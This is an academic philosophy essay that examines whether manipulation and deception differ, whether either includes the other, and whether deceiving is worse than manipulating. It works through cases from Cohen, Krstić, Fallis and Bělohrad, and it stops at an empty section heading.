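Most philosophers avoid defining manipulation as wrongful influence other than coercion, which they call a moralised definition. Allen Wood objects that it would make moral argument empty. If "manipulative" just means "wrongfully influencing", then calling an advertisement manipulative doesn't explain why it is wrong. Wood would rather use the word for facts about the advertisement that people can establish before judging it.

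There also seem to be cases of manipulation that nobody minds. In Wood's example, a politician silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security guards drag him out, and the audience might well applaud. A defender of the moralised definition would have to say that this wasn't manipulation or that the applause was misplaced.

One argument for a moralised definition is that people hardly ever use "manipulative" as a compliment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that a wholly neutral definition would miss part of what people usually mean by the word. But a definition can explain manipulation's bad reputation without including it. The word "killing" is neutral in that a killing may be justified, yet nobody thinks killings are usually fine. Similarly, philosophers can define manipulation by features that people already have reason to dislike, such as inducing mistakes,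 and leave open whether a given case is wrong. Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, reports that most philosophers expect to be able to describe what makes manipulation wrong in non-moral terms, though they disagree about what that is.

This affects the phrase "artful or unfair means" in the working definition of manipulation. If "unfair" meant "morally wrong", the definition would be partly moral, and it would be circular to call a message unfair because it was manipulative. "Unfair" is better read as standing for a description of how the influence works. "Trickery or pressure" is a good enough description for most purposes, though it misses the beggar and a few other cases. Someone who shows that Ana used either of them has shown that she manipulated her brother, but still has to argue that she wronged him.

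Judging whether a guilt trip is manipulative still requires answering one moral question. Whether Ana has tricked her brother into excessive guilt depends on how much guilt he should feel, and so on what he owes her for a week at his bedside. But people can decide what he owes her without first deciding whether she treated him unfairly.

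## Whether the difference lies in false information or impaired judgment

If Ana falsely tells her brother that the trains are on strike, she gives him a false belief. If she makes him feel guiltier than he should, she may also make him falsely believe that he owes her more than he does. Under the traditional definition, she has deceived him in both cases if she meant him to believe it and does not believe it herself. Cohen argued in 2018 that this definition is too broad, because some ways of intentionally causing a false belief are manipulation but not deception. He calls them "non-deceptive manipulation that causes false beliefs", or misleading manipulation for short.

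### A wrong price and a talkative waiter

Manipulation can cause false beliefs without deceiving anyone. In one of Cohen's examples, Paul tries to make Mary like him, and his efforts also give her some false beliefs he did not intend. Defenders of the traditional definition of deception can agree that Paul has not deceived her, because that definition requires an intention to cause a false belief. Cohen makes a more controversial claim about people who do intend the false belief.

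Cohen starts from two phrases that sound equivalent, "convincing someone of a falsehood" and "causing someone to have a false belief". The operation on the sleeping Ben shows that they differ. Requiring deceivers to engage their victims' judgment would exclude the operation, but Cohen thinks this requirement is too weak, because someone can engage another person's judgment and still cause the false belief by making them judge badly.

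A restaurant bill illustrates Cohen's distinction. If the waiter writes $18 for a dish that costs $12, a customer who adds up the bill will get the wrong total however good her arithmetic is. If the prices are right but the waiter keeps talking so that she loses count, she will also get the wrong total, this time because she added incorrectly. In Cohen's terms, the wrong price interferes with the "content" of her judgment and the chatter with its "form". He holds that deception works through content and misleading manipulation through form. At this stage he still had a working definition of manipulation, close to Noggle's, on which manipulators influence people in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgment.

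### Colours and smells

Cohen's main example is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. A rival sells the same drug in orange pills. Customers come to believe, falsely, that the blue pills are stronger, and they buy more of them, as the company intended. On Cohen's reading, Kant's suitcase conveys the proposition that its owner is about to travel. But a pill has to be some colour, and the blue only triggers an association, so the company has not expressed anything that could be false.

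A seller who makes her house smell of fresh pine does something similar. Savvy buyers who would otherwise have valued the house accurately now think it is worth more than the market price. They have still seen the house as it is, and Cohen points out that they can keep the scent after they move in. He uses both examples to show that someone can intentionally cause a false belief through the victim's own judgment without communicating anything untrue.

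Cohen also denies that the company deceives customers by not explaining why it chose blue. The size of the pill, the brand name and the wording of the leaflet affect people too, and an explanation of all these choices would be absurdly long.

The examples are fairly persuasive, but they are open to doubt. The pill example works only if the customers' belief is false, and it might not be. People who expect a pill to calm them may well feel calmer after taking it, in which case the blue pills would work better. A sceptic could also doubt that colours and scents produce beliefs rather than just pleasant feelings. Cohen replies that he needs only some cases in which they produce beliefs, and that there is good evidence for such cases.

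If the seller chose the pine scent to hide the smell of damp, most people would call that deception. Cohen would presumably agree, since he says that a seller who conceals a defect deceives the buyer. But it is hard to see why the smell of pine should convey a proposition in a damp house but not in a dry one.

### Misleading people with the truth

Cohen next considers people who cause false beliefs by communicating truths. A doctor seeking a patient's consent might disclose so much accurate detail that the patient misunderstands the treatment. Cohen thinks it defies common sense to call this deception, because the doctor has told the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. The doctor has instead overloaded the patient's judgment.

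In another case, a shop has a sign saying that card payments carry a 3% surcharge. The shop next door has the same prices but advertises a discount for cash. In both shops, an item might cost $100 in cash and $103 by card, but most people will conclude that the shop with the discount is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the discount sign convinced people of a falsehood, the surcharge sign would have to as well, because the two signs give equivalent information. He adds that if 95% of customers pay by card, "cash discount" is also the most natural description.

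The jingle example is meant to isolate the effect of something other than a statement. An advertiser sets accurate information about a product to an upbeat tune. People come to like things they repeatedly encounter alongside something pleasant, an effect psychologists call evaluative conditioning, and they may then form unfounded beliefs about the product. Because the information would be just as accurate without the music, Cohen attributes the false beliefs to the music's effect on people's judgment.

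In 2025, Cohen added a case about timing. A speaker wants a colleague to be furious with a third person, Y. She describes a blunder, knowing that the colleague will immediately suspect Y, and waits a few sentences before saying that Z was responsible. By then the colleague is angry, and the correction doesn't fully calm him. Cohen says this normally isn't deception. But for those few sentences the colleague holds a false belief that the speaker intended him to hold, so on the traditional definition she did deceive him.

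Cohen concludes from the 2018 cases that deceivers must communicate a falsehood. He counts a false implicature as a falsehood, so Mary's answer about Valentino is still deception. His view therefore depends heavily on what a competent listener would take someone to mean. A doctor who puts the one serious risk on page 40 arguably implies that it is minor, since patients expect to hear the important things first. By calling the usual price a discount, a shop where nearly everyone pays cash arguably implies that its customers are getting a bargain. If so, both have communicated falsehoods, and Cohen would have to call them deceivers. The jingle is harder to reinterpret this way.

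### A lie that seems too risky to be a lie

According to Cohen, communicating a falsehood isn't sufficient for deception either. His example is abstract, but here is a version set in an office. A man falsely tells his boss that he missed a meeting because a government minister phoned to ask his advice. She finds this absurd and doesn't believe it. Then she reflects that she could easily check, that he would lose his job if he were lying, and that he is too timid to take such a risk. She concludes that the story must be true, as he expected her to.

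On Cohen's view, the man manipulated his boss rather than deceiving her, because he got her to mislead herself. She rejected his statement when she heard it, and came to believe it only because she misjudged how bold he was.

Cohen's full condition is therefore that a deceiver communicates a falsehood that is the direct cause of the victim's false belief. By "direct cause" he means whatever the victim takes to justify the belief. He compares the condition to the Gettier problem in the theory of knowledge. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't seem to know the time, because the clock would have shown the same time at any hour. Knowledge seems to need the right connection between the truth and a person's justification. Cohen thinks deception needs a similar connection between the falsehood and the victim's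 justification.

The office case is the least convincing part of his argument. Most people would say that the man deceived his boss by lying to her. Careful listeners rarely believe a statement unless they also believe something about the speaker, such as that she is honest or has no reason to lie. If the boss's belief that the man is timid means that she wasn't deceived, it is unclear why a belief that the speaker is honest wouldn't mean the same for the victims of many ordinary lies. Cohen could reply that people who trust an honest-looking liar are still relying on what he said, but the boss is also relying on what the man said, because his timidity alone would have given her no reason to think that a minister had phoned.

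Double bluffs cause a similar difficulty. Suppose a man knows that his rival never believes him, and truthfully tells the rival that he is going to bid for a house. The rival concludes that he won't bid, and stays at home. The man hasn't communicated a falsehood, so on Cohen's condition he can't have deceived anyone. Yet Cohen allowed in a footnote that some double bluffs are deceptions, without saying which, and in 2023 he gave double bluffing as a clear example of deceit that is also manipulative. This seems inconsistent with requiring deceivers to communicate a falsehood.

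### False details in a true story

Cohen makes one more exception, for falsehoods that help people to understand. Someone may have lived through events so improbable that nobody would believe an accurate account, so she changes some details to make her listeners accept the main story, which is true. They now have false beliefs about the details, but Cohen denies that she has deceived them, provided she knows that the exact truth would have left them wrong about the story as a whole and has good grounds for thinking that the whole is what they care about.

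His real-life example is the official who wrote the minutes of the British War Cabinet during the Second World War. The discussions were often incoherent, and one impatient general tended to say "China" when he meant Russia. The official recorded what he thought people had meant, and his minutes later won praise for being close to the truth.

The minutes don't support the exception very well. People don't usually read minutes as a transcript, so the official may not have given anyone a false belief. The woman with the improbable story does seem to have deceived her listeners about the details, though for a good reason. Calling this justified deception explains why a listener who repeated one of those details, and turned out to be wrong, would have some right to be annoyed with her.

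### Good reasoning that ends in a false belief

Cohen infers that people who cause false beliefs while communicating only truths must do so by interfering with how judgment works. This inference is doubtful, because good reasoning from true observations can lead to false conclusions. Suppose a landlord shows a flat only on Mondays, when the nightclub downstairs is closed. A tenant visits three times, hears nothing, and concludes that the flat is quiet. He has reasoned sensibly, and the landlord has done nothing to impair his judgment. Cohen could say that the landlord has conveyed a falsehood, namely that Mondays are typical. But if the landlord has let the tenant think that Monday was his own idea, the tenant won't take the silence as a message from anyone, and the landlord still seems to have deceived him.

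In *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, Krstić and Saville (2019) raise two objections along these lines. One is that deception under uncertainty need not add any false premise to the victim's reasoning. For example, a poker player with a weak hand raises the bet. Her opponent knows that about one in three of her raises is a bluff, so he thinks she probably has a strong hand, and he folds. His premises are all true and his inference is reasonable, but she has misled him as she hoped to.

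Cohen might say that the bluffer's raise communicates a falsehood, "I have a strong hand". But her opponent doesn't take her word for it, just as the boss didn't take the man's word about the minister. So the bluff isn't deception under Cohen's condition, which would surprise most poker players. The traditional definition doesn't fit perfectly either, since the opponent never quite believes that her hand is strong. To cover this case, the definition would have to include making people more confident of something false.

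The other objection is that manipulators can use a victim's reasoning without interfering with it. Cohen's 2025 book contains cases that support this objection and count against his own earlier definition of manipulation. In one, taken from Moti Gorin, Jacques believes in God and is convinced that without God he would have no reason to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, shows him the strongest arguments against God's existence. Jacques considers them carefully, accepts them and kills himself. James has manipulated Jacques without impairing his reasoning.

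A milder case involves Daphne, who wants Gabby to choose option D rather than option A. Gabby is indifferent between the two. Daphne gives her reasonable arguments for B, then for moving to C, and finally for moving to D. Gabby makes no mistake and ends up with something she was always happy to have, but she has played a part in a plan she knew nothing about.

These two cases weaken the 2018 distinction less than they might seem to, because Gabby acquires no false belief and James's plan doesn't depend on whether his conclusion is true. Cohen could give up his general definition of manipulation and still maintain that misleading manipulation works by impairing judgment. The landlord and the poker player are a bigger problem for him, because they mislead people whose judgment is unimpaired.

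Krstić and Saville propose that deception is covert manipulation. As Cohen quotes them, "purposeful covert manipulations constitute deception", while open ones are only manipulation. The poker player then counts as a deceiver, but Ana does not, because her brother sees through her guilt trip. The proposal also seems to reverse Cohen's verdicts on the blue pill and the pine scent, since customers don't notice how either affects them. But it looks too broad, because it also covers a surgeon who mentions the 90% survival rate to get a patient's consent. The surgeon influences the patient covertly, yet the patient may not end up believing anything false. To exclude the surgeon, the definition would need at least a further requirement about false beliefs.

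Krstić, who co-wrote the proposal, has since abandoned it. In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), he explains that he had intended to defend the view that deception is a kind of manipulation, but that arguments by Don Fallis and others changed his mind. He now defines deception by its function, which makes the company's reason for choosing blue pills important. The colour seems to be deceptive if the company chose it so that customers would overrate the pills, but not if the company chose it to match its logo. His change of mind does not weaken the objections to Cohen, which don't depend on the idea of covert manipulation.

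### Evidence that is not a message

Fallis agrees with Cohen that misleading manipulation exists, and thinks it is even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he argues that Cohen's definition of deception wrongly excludes clear cases, and in 2024 he defended a definition based on evidence instead. He also rejects Cohen's view that deceiving is morally worse than manipulating, which he thinks would imply that much of what happens on the internet is morally better than old-fashioned deception.

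A definition based on evidence handles the cases that trouble Cohen better, because evidence doesn't have to be a message. Silence on a Monday is misleading evidence that a flat is quiet, even if the tenant doesn't think anyone is telling him so. The same is true of Kant's suitcase if the thief thinks nobody knows he is watching. The timid employee gives his boss evidence by saying something so risky, and the poker player gives her opponent evidence by raising. On this approach, all four cases count as deception, which is probably what most people would say. The drug company's case doesn't, at least with customers to whom blue simply looks calming.

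What counts as evidence, however, is not always obvious. Suppose an online shop lists its most profitable kettle first. Some customers assume that the first kettle is the most popular, so its position is misleading evidence for them. Others buy it because they see it first, without concluding anything from its position. If the shop intended both effects, it deceived some customers and only manipulated others with the same page. That may be the right answer, but it means that nobody can classify a page just by looking at it. The pills raise a similar problem, since a few customers may reason that manufacturers make their strongest tranquillisers blue.

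### Doing both at once

Krstić (2024) also criticizes Cohen's distinction, rejecting what he takes to be the strongest argument for it. According to this argument, compromising a victim's reasoning is manipulative but not deceptive, while exposing the victim to misleading evidence that justifies a false belief is deceptive but not manipulative. Philosophers have often relied on this argument to dismiss the traditional definition, which Krstić thinks fits people's most basic intuitions about deception.

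The restaurant example shows one difficulty with the argument. A waiter could write down the wrong price and then chatter so that the customer doesn't check it. He would be both giving her false information and impairing her judgment, and the chatter wouldn't make the false price less deceptive. Iago does both to Othello. Cohen accepts that deception and manipulation can overlap, and wrote in 2023 that people who deceive without lying typically have to manipulate as well, because they must plan how their victims will interpret what they say or do. Showing that someone impaired a victim's reasoning therefore doesn't rule out deception.

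The harder case is the waiter who writes down the right prices and only hopes that the customer will lose count. On the traditional definition, he has deceived her about the total, which sounds slightly odd. Cohen relies on reactions of this kind. He also argues that if blue pills and pine scents were deceptive, they could not be legitimate ways of selling things. But people may tolerate some minor deceptions in selling, and a slightly odd description is a weak reason to give up a simple definition. A better reason to think the talkative waiter doesn't deceive his customer is that he gives her no evidence for the wrong total and only makes it harder for her to reach the right one.

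## Whether deception is a kind of manipulation, or the reverse

If the talkative waiter manipulates his customer without deceiving her, not all manipulation is deception. Radim Bělohrad would probably reply that the waiter does deceive her, though not about the bill. She takes him for a friendly man who likes to chat, and he wants her to think so, because the trick would fail if she knew why he was talking. On this view, manipulators always deceive people about their intentions, so manipulation is a kind of deception. Philosophers who explain manipulation as trickery hold the reverse, that deception is a kind of manipulation. In 2023 Cohen argued that both views are wrong and that deception and manipulation only partly overlap.

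### Manipulators who hide what they want

As Cohen reconstructs it, Bělohrad's argument is that manipulators always hide their true intentions, and that hiding them is deception. Other writers have found similar ideas plausible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Goodin proposed in 1980 that an influence is manipulative if it is deceptive and goes against what the person would presumably want. Nathaniel Klemp calls manipulative acts the antithesis of sincere ones.

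Yet some manipulators hide nothing. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother objects to a trivial decision about her daughter's own life. She reminds her daughter how hard it was to raise her and asks how she can do this to her mother. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and admits that it tends to work anyway. In another example, Delilah puts on a sexy robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep to himself. Samson finds the tactic obvious, but it mostly works.

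A case about flattery is a less convincing example of manipulation without deception. Dan feels lazy, so he gets John to do a maths problem by saying that it is a bit too difficult for Dan and that John will solve it in no time. John knows that he himself is vain about such things. But Dan's remark about the difficulty seems false, so he avoids deceiving John only if John also realises that Dan could do the problem.

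Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks it matters whether the manipulator could be fully explicit about her intentions. Cohen doubts this. A mother who announces that she could make her daughter feel guilty, without trying to, hasn't manipulated anyone. Her reproach would affect the daughter, and it could do so even if the daughter understood it. Cohen seems right, at least if deceiving people means that they end up with a false belief. The daughter has no false belief about what her mother wants, whether or not her mother has said it aloud.

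Bělohrad could give a better reply. He holds that people can manipulate by projecting an intention they don't have, even if nobody falls for it, just as a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. If the mother is faking grief to get her way, she is trying to deceive a daughter who knows her too well. But she may be truly hurt, want her daughter to feel bad about it, and not mind if her daughter knows this. Bělohrad would have to say that this mother isn't manipulating her daughter, which is hard to believe.

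Cohen also thinks that some manipulators can say exactly what they are doing. His example is the open-label placebo, a dummy pill that a doctor honestly describes as one. Growing evidence that such pills can still help patients suggests that some non-rational influences work even when fully disclosed, but it is much less clear that the doctor manipulates anyone. The patient knows what is in the pill and why the doctor is offering it, and takes it hoping to feel better, as people do with most medicines. The mother's guilt trip is a better counterexample, because people call guilt trips manipulative without relying on a theory of manipulation.

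An example from Cohen's 2025 book falls somewhere in between. Someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". Presumably everyone in the queue has to make copies, so this is hardly a reason, but research found that it worked just as well as claiming to be in a rush. The person asking says nothing false and obviously wants to go first, but he doesn't reveal that he expects people to respond to the form of a reason without considering its content. He therefore hides his intentions only if they include his method as well as his goal. Bělohrad's claim is more plausible about methods, since many manipulators are happy to reveal what they want but not how they mean to get it, although the mother hides neither.

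### Why open manipulation is not all coercion

Bělohrad can still say that open manipulation is really coercion. His reasoning is presumably that if people see what someone is doing to them and still can't resist, the influence must be irresistible, and irresistible influence is coercive. In one case he discusses, taken from Rudinow, a wife who wants her husband to stay at home openly sets out to seduce him. Bělohrad points out that she is certain her husband won't be able to resist, and thinks this is why she can be open.

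Cohen answers that treating open seduction as coercion would have absurd consequences. People who act under coercion normally aren't to blame for what they do, so an unfaithful husband could clear himself in an alimony case by showing that the other woman had seduced him openly. Worse, sex that resulted from open seduction would count, at least on the face of it, as rape. These consequences are enough to show that ordinary seduction isn't coercion.

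He also extends Rudinow's story. The husband realises that he gets nothing if he simply stays at home, so he starts pretending that he needs to go out in order to enjoy his wife's attempts to seduce him. His wife realises this and decides that it is still best to carry on. If open seduction were coercion, each would be coercing the other, even though both entered and stayed in the arrangement voluntarily. The voluntariness matters more than the symmetry, since two blackmailers with photographs of each other might well coerce each other.

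The mildest case, and perhaps the most useful, is that drug companies often choose very attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know exactly what the representatives want, and all they get is some pleasant personal attention. Companies keep paying for this, and Cohen infers that it works. This is weak evidence, since the visits might be profitable for other reasons, such as reminding doctors that a drug exists. But if the attention does sway some doctors, the representatives clearly haven't coerced them.

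The mother doesn't coerce her daughter either. She uses no force, and the worst the daughter faces is probably an unpleasant evening. The daughter's giving in doesn't show that she couldn't have held out, since people often knowingly give in to things they could have resisted. Cohen adds that seeing through an influence normally gives people more control over how they respond. So if open guilt trips were coercive, hidden ones would be even more coercive, and Bělohrad would have very little manipulation left to explain.

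### A shelf for a neighbour's sake

Bělohrad's argument fails if some manipulators are open about their intentions. Cohen also argues that manipulators who hide their intentions don't always deceive. He relies partly on his general view that speakers in a conversation give no guarantee about their motives, and partly on a story about two neighbours.

Isaac has recovered quite well from a stroke, but the minor disability that remains makes him feel worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers how proud he used to be of his carpentry. She also knows he has a soft spot for her. So she knocks on his door and says she really needs a shelf, and before she can finish he suggests taking measurements. Nicole gives up on the shelves in her favourite shop and is happy to have found a way to raise his self-respect.

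Cohen says that Nicole manipulates Isaac by playing on his vanity, his liking for her and perhaps his wish to rescue a woman in need. She also expects him to think that she came to get help, when she came to give it. Yet Cohen finds it far-fetched to say that she deceives him. She told him truthfully that she needed a shelf. Neighbours don't normally expect each other to announce their kind motives, and having to do so would make it much harder to help people without hurting their pride.

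The case of Nicole is weaker than it looks, though many people would hesitate to accuse her of deception. Cohen grants that she intentionally gave Isaac a false belief about her motive, which is deception on Carson's definition. The point about pride shows only that deceiving him may have been kind. It is also doubtful that she manipulated him. She asked a good carpenter for a shelf she needed, and his pride in being able to make one seems entirely fitting, so a trickery theorist could call this tact. The story will mainly persuade people who already agree with Cohen that deception requires a warrant of truth. The example of the mother's guilt trip doesn't depend on that requirement, since her daughter believes nothing false.

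Bělohrad also argued that because manipulation always contains deception, and there is always something to be said against deception, there is always something to be said against manipulation. Philosophers who reject this argument need another answer to a question Noggle raised in 1996: if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it involves deception, what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong? Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is not pro tanto wrong, because no feature that might make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. The open guilt trip supports his claim about deception but doesn't settle whether manipulation always has some other fault.

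### Deceivers who do not manipulate

Cohen offered three counterexamples to the reverse claim, that all deception is manipulation. This claim seems easier to defend, because if manipulation is trickery, deceiving people is the most obvious way to manipulate them. Cohen knew of nobody who had tried to refute this reasoning directly.

Deception that nobody intends may not be manipulation. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, allow that people can deceive without meaning to. Krstić agrees in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, pointing out that animals and plants deceive although most of them can't form intentions. A human case might be a shop assistant who has smiled at rude customers for so many years that she no longer notices. If the function of the habit is to make customers think she likes them, she may be deceiving them without intending to. Cohen holds that manipulation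 has to be intentional, so on his view she would not be manipulating them.

This counterexample will not persuade anyone who accepts the traditional definition, on which deception has to be intentional. But not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be intentional either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example of Kate Manne's in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who, she thinks, pay her too little attention. This looks like a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, though Joan doesn't consciously intend to. Cohen replies that Joan still clearly intends to influence them, even if she wouldn't call it manipulation. That is a fair reply, but if an unacknowledged intention is enough for manipulation, the shop assistant may have one too.

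In another counterexample, Larry answers ordinary questions with beautiful, believable lies purely because he enjoys making them up, and he doesn't care how they affect his listeners. Cohen contrasts him with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "bullshitter", who cares about the effect of his words but not about whether they are true. In Cohen's view, Larry deceives people, since he knowingly tells them falsehoods where they expect the truth, but he doesn't manipulate them, since he isn't trying to influence them.

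This example is probably the weakest of the three. On the traditional definition, Larry deceives his listeners only if he intends them to believe his stories. If he does, he intends to influence them, and Cohen's reason for denying that this is manipulation no longer applies. If he doesn't, he is lying without deceiving, like Carson's frightened witness. Cohen dismisses any indirect intention of Larry's as too trivial to make him a manipulator, but then it also seems too trivial to make him a deceiver on the traditional definition. Cohen acknowledges that the example depends on a particular view of deception. When he returned to the question in his 2025 book, he argued only from the remaining case.

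In that case, a passer-by asks Smith, who is in a grumpy mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows the answer but fears that giving it will lead to another question, so he says "No clue!" and the passer-by walks on. If the passer-by believes him, Smith has deceived him about what Smith knows. Because Smith meant to do so, this is also deception on the traditional definition.

Cohen doesn't think that Smith manipulated the passer-by, because the lie is so unlike what people call pulling someone's strings. Manipulators pay attention to their victims, work out how to influence them from within, and give them a part in some scheme. Smith just wants the man to go away. His lie misleads because of what the words mean, and telling it takes no more insight into the listener than telling the truth would. Cohen suggests that a crude lie can feel closer to coercion than to manipulation,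 as if Smith had forced the passer-by's head round to stop him seeing what was there.

This is the best of the three counterexamples. Hardly anyone would complain that a man at a crossing had manipulated them, and the case doesn't rely on an unusual view of deception. But Cohen exaggerates when he says that the lie requires no attention to the passer-by. Smith predicts that a true answer may lead to another question and picks a reply that won't, which steers the passer-by slightly. A trickery theorist could also say that the lie is a very mundane kind of manipulation, and that people don't call it manipulation because "he lied" is more exact. Noggle included outright lies among his examples of manipulative action in 1996.

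Cohen calls his analysis of the case strongly suggestive but not decisive, because philosophers have no comprehensive theory of manipulation to test it against. His later view that manipulation is a cluster of features supports an even more modest conclusion. Smith's lie has at least two of those features, since it isn't transparent and serves only Smith, so it may be better to call it a very poor example of manipulation than to say it is clearly something else. People who accept Cohen's verdict also have to define trickery a little more narrowly than inducing a faulty belief, so that it requires some working on the other person.

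### Where the two overlap

Many acts are clearly both deceptive and manipulative. In one of Cohen's examples, someone asks whether Nicky is at home, and the speaker answers that she is not home on Wednesdays. This is true, but today isn't Wednesday, and the speaker knows that the listener thinks it is. Unlike Smith, the speaker has to plan for what the listener will conclude, which is why Cohen thinks deceiving without lying may be a better model of manipulative deception than lying. But some lies, such as the timid employee's story about the minister's phone call, take just as much planning.

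It therefore seems most plausible that deception and manipulation partly overlap, though the evidence is uneven. The open guilt trip is very strong evidence that some manipulation isn't deception. The claim that some deception isn't manipulation rests mainly on Smith's lie, and people who define manipulation as trickery can reasonably reject that claim and count the lie as both. Rational persuasion is neither, and nor is some coercion, since a robber with a real gun needn't deceive or manipulate anyone.

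| | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Deception** | Saying that Nicky is not home on Wednesdays to someone who wrongly thinks it is Wednesday | Smith saying "No clue!" to a passer-by when he knows the way |
| **Not deception** | The mother making her daughter feel guilty when the daughter sees exactly what she is doing | Ana truthfully telling her brother that the first train gets in too late |

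## Whether deceiving is worse than manipulating

It isn't easy to say whether Smith, who deceived the passer-by without obviously manipulating him, behaved worse than the mother, who manipulated her daughter without deceiving her. Philosophers have mostly argued about the narrower question of whether lying is worse than misleading someone with true words. Cohen thinks the clearest moral difference is instead between deception of any kind and misleading manipulation, and that deceiving is normally worse.

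His argument has three premises:

- People have a duty not to communicate falsehoods. This is a negative duty, which means that they can fulfil it by refraining from something.
- If they also have a duty to make sure that others judge soundly, it is a positive duty, which requires them to do something.
- Positive duties are weaker than negative ones, or aren't duties at all.

Deceiving is normally worse than manipulating because a deceiver breaks the negative duty, while someone who misleads people only by manipulating them fails, at worst, in the positive one. In the restaurant, the waiter who writes down the wrong price breaks the negative duty. The waiter who chatters until the customer loses count has, on this view, only failed to ensure that she adds up properly.

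Cohen accepts that the third premise has exceptions, because some people are responsible for others in ways that make a positive duty as strict as a negative one. For example, a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse herself by saying that she merely did nothing.

### Refraining and helping

The second premise is harder to accept. The complaint against the talkative waiter is that he talked in order to make the customer lose count while adding up her bill, and he could have avoided this by keeping quiet. Making sure that she added it up correctly would be a positive duty, since he would have to stand over her and check the sum, but nobody complains that he failed to do that. Similarly, people have a duty not to stick out a foot and trip strangers, even though they have no general duty to keep strangers from tripping.

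Cohen rejects a tradition, which he associates with Augustine and Kant, that treats only lying as a breach of a negative duty. On that view, when Mary truthfully tells John that Valentino has been ill, John is responsible for any false conclusion he draws, and Mary has at most failed to help him avoid it. Cohen objects that the rules for what words imply are as much a part of language as their literal meaning. Critics can make a similar argument against Cohen. People's biases are often as predictable as their understanding of hints, and someone who deliberately triggers a bias can't easily deny responsibility for the result.

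The duties don't always correspond to deception and manipulation in the way Cohen needs, either. Carson's tax adviser keeps quiet about an exemption and relies on her client to conclude that there isn't one. She can avoid deceiving him only by speaking, so her duty not to deceive requires her to act. Cohen can treat her as one of his exceptions because she has a professional responsibility, but the example shows that breaking a positive duty can be just as serious as breaking a negative one.

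### Choosing an influence that nobody could avoid

Cohen has a better answer for the blue pills. The waiter could have said nothing, but a pill has to be some colour, so the drug company had no neutral option. To avoid biasing anyone, it would have to examine the effects of every colour, name and phrase in the leaflet, which does begin to look like a positive duty.

Defenders of nudges make a related argument. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better, such as putting salad at eye level in a cafeteria. They point out that something has to go at eye level, so it seems odd to call the manager manipulative for choosing the salad.

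The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview on a subway so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another. He notices a rival for the job and deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones couldn't have avoided bumping into somebody, but that doesn't excuse bumping his rival off the train on purpose.

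The story shows that an influence can be wrong even if some influence of the same kind was bound to occur, but not that every chosen influence is wrong. If Jones has to lean on somebody, he does nothing wrong by leaning away from a passenger with a broken arm. Similarly, a surgeon has to mention either survival or death first. She might start with survival because frightened patients then follow the rest of the explanation better, or because she earns a fee for each operation. She had to choose an order in either case, so that can't be what makes the first choice better. Her purpose and the effect on the patient matter more.

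By that standard, the drug company's choice of blue is closer to the shove, though a very gentle one, because the company wanted customers to overrate its pills. Much misleading manipulation is also easy to avoid, since an advertisement doesn't need a tune and a house for sale doesn't need to smell of pine.

### Manipulation that needs no excuse

Cohen also defends his ranking by arguing that deception is pro tanto wrong and manipulation isn't. He counts smiling to put others at ease, keeping thoughts to oneself and waiting for a good moment to ask a favour as manipulation, and thinks normal social life would be practically impossible without such behaviour. He thinks someone who never manipulated would be helpless, since even toddlers do it, and so candid that nobody could stand her company. In his 2025 book he goes further and argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, and only seems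 so because its most extreme examples are bad.

Marcia Baron agrees with part of this. She wrote in 2014 that some manipulation is "not even regrettable", and that harmless manipulation shades into perfectly proper behaviour more than harmless deception does. But she still presumes that manipulation is wrong. The circumstances may defeat this presumption entirely, so that the manipulator has done nothing wrong, or they may leave a wrong that other considerations outweigh.

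An emergency might outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone, or it might remove the presumption that manipulation is wrong. The difference matters when there is another way to get the same result. Suppose an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If the manipulation was still wrong but saving lives outweighed that wrong, he should have used a more honest method if he had one. If the emergency removed the presumption, he had no moral reason to look for one.

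But manipulation probably doesn't differ from deception in this respect. Bluffing at poker is deceptive, yet nobody owes an opponent an apology for it. Cohen might answer that a bluff isn't deception, as his definition seems to imply. But then he is excluding innocent cases from deception while counting smiles and good timing as manipulation, which makes manipulation look better on average.

Even if some manipulation is innocent, wrongful manipulation may be as bad as wrongful deception, or worse. James, who argued his religious cousin into suicide for an inheritance, behaved far worse than Smith, who lied about knowing the way to the market. Cohen says only that deceiving is *normally* worse, so one case doesn't refute him. But the case does mean that people can infer very little about how to judge harmful manipulation from the fact that some manipulation is harmless.

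### Misleading people online

Fallis objects in *Deceiving versus manipulating* that Cohen's ranking would make the internet's many misleading manipulations a moral improvement on old-fashioned deception.

Cohen could accept part of this conclusion. A shop that used to lie about its discounts, and now merely lists its most profitable kettle first, has arguably become a little more honest. But people who worry about the internet may be worried about how often websites mislead them and how many people each website reaches. A ranking of single acts doesn't cover that, because many small wrongs can together be worse than one large one.

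The objection is stronger when the two acts are otherwise alike. Suppose two shops get the same customer to overpay by the same amount, one with a false statement and the other with a page that its designers adjusted until it confused people. The second shop doesn't seem to deserve a milder judgment. Fallis's own definition, on which deceivers supply misleading evidence, doesn't provide a reason for one, because supplying misleading evidence and disrupting someone's reasoning are both acts that people could refrain from.

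General rankings of wrongs like deception and manipulation are hard to defend. Many philosophers assume that coercing someone is worse than deceiving them, other things being equal, but *Why deception is worse than coercion* (Mahon 2024) argues the opposite. It may be better to compare deception and manipulation by asking what makes manipulation wrong.

### A friend who wants another hour

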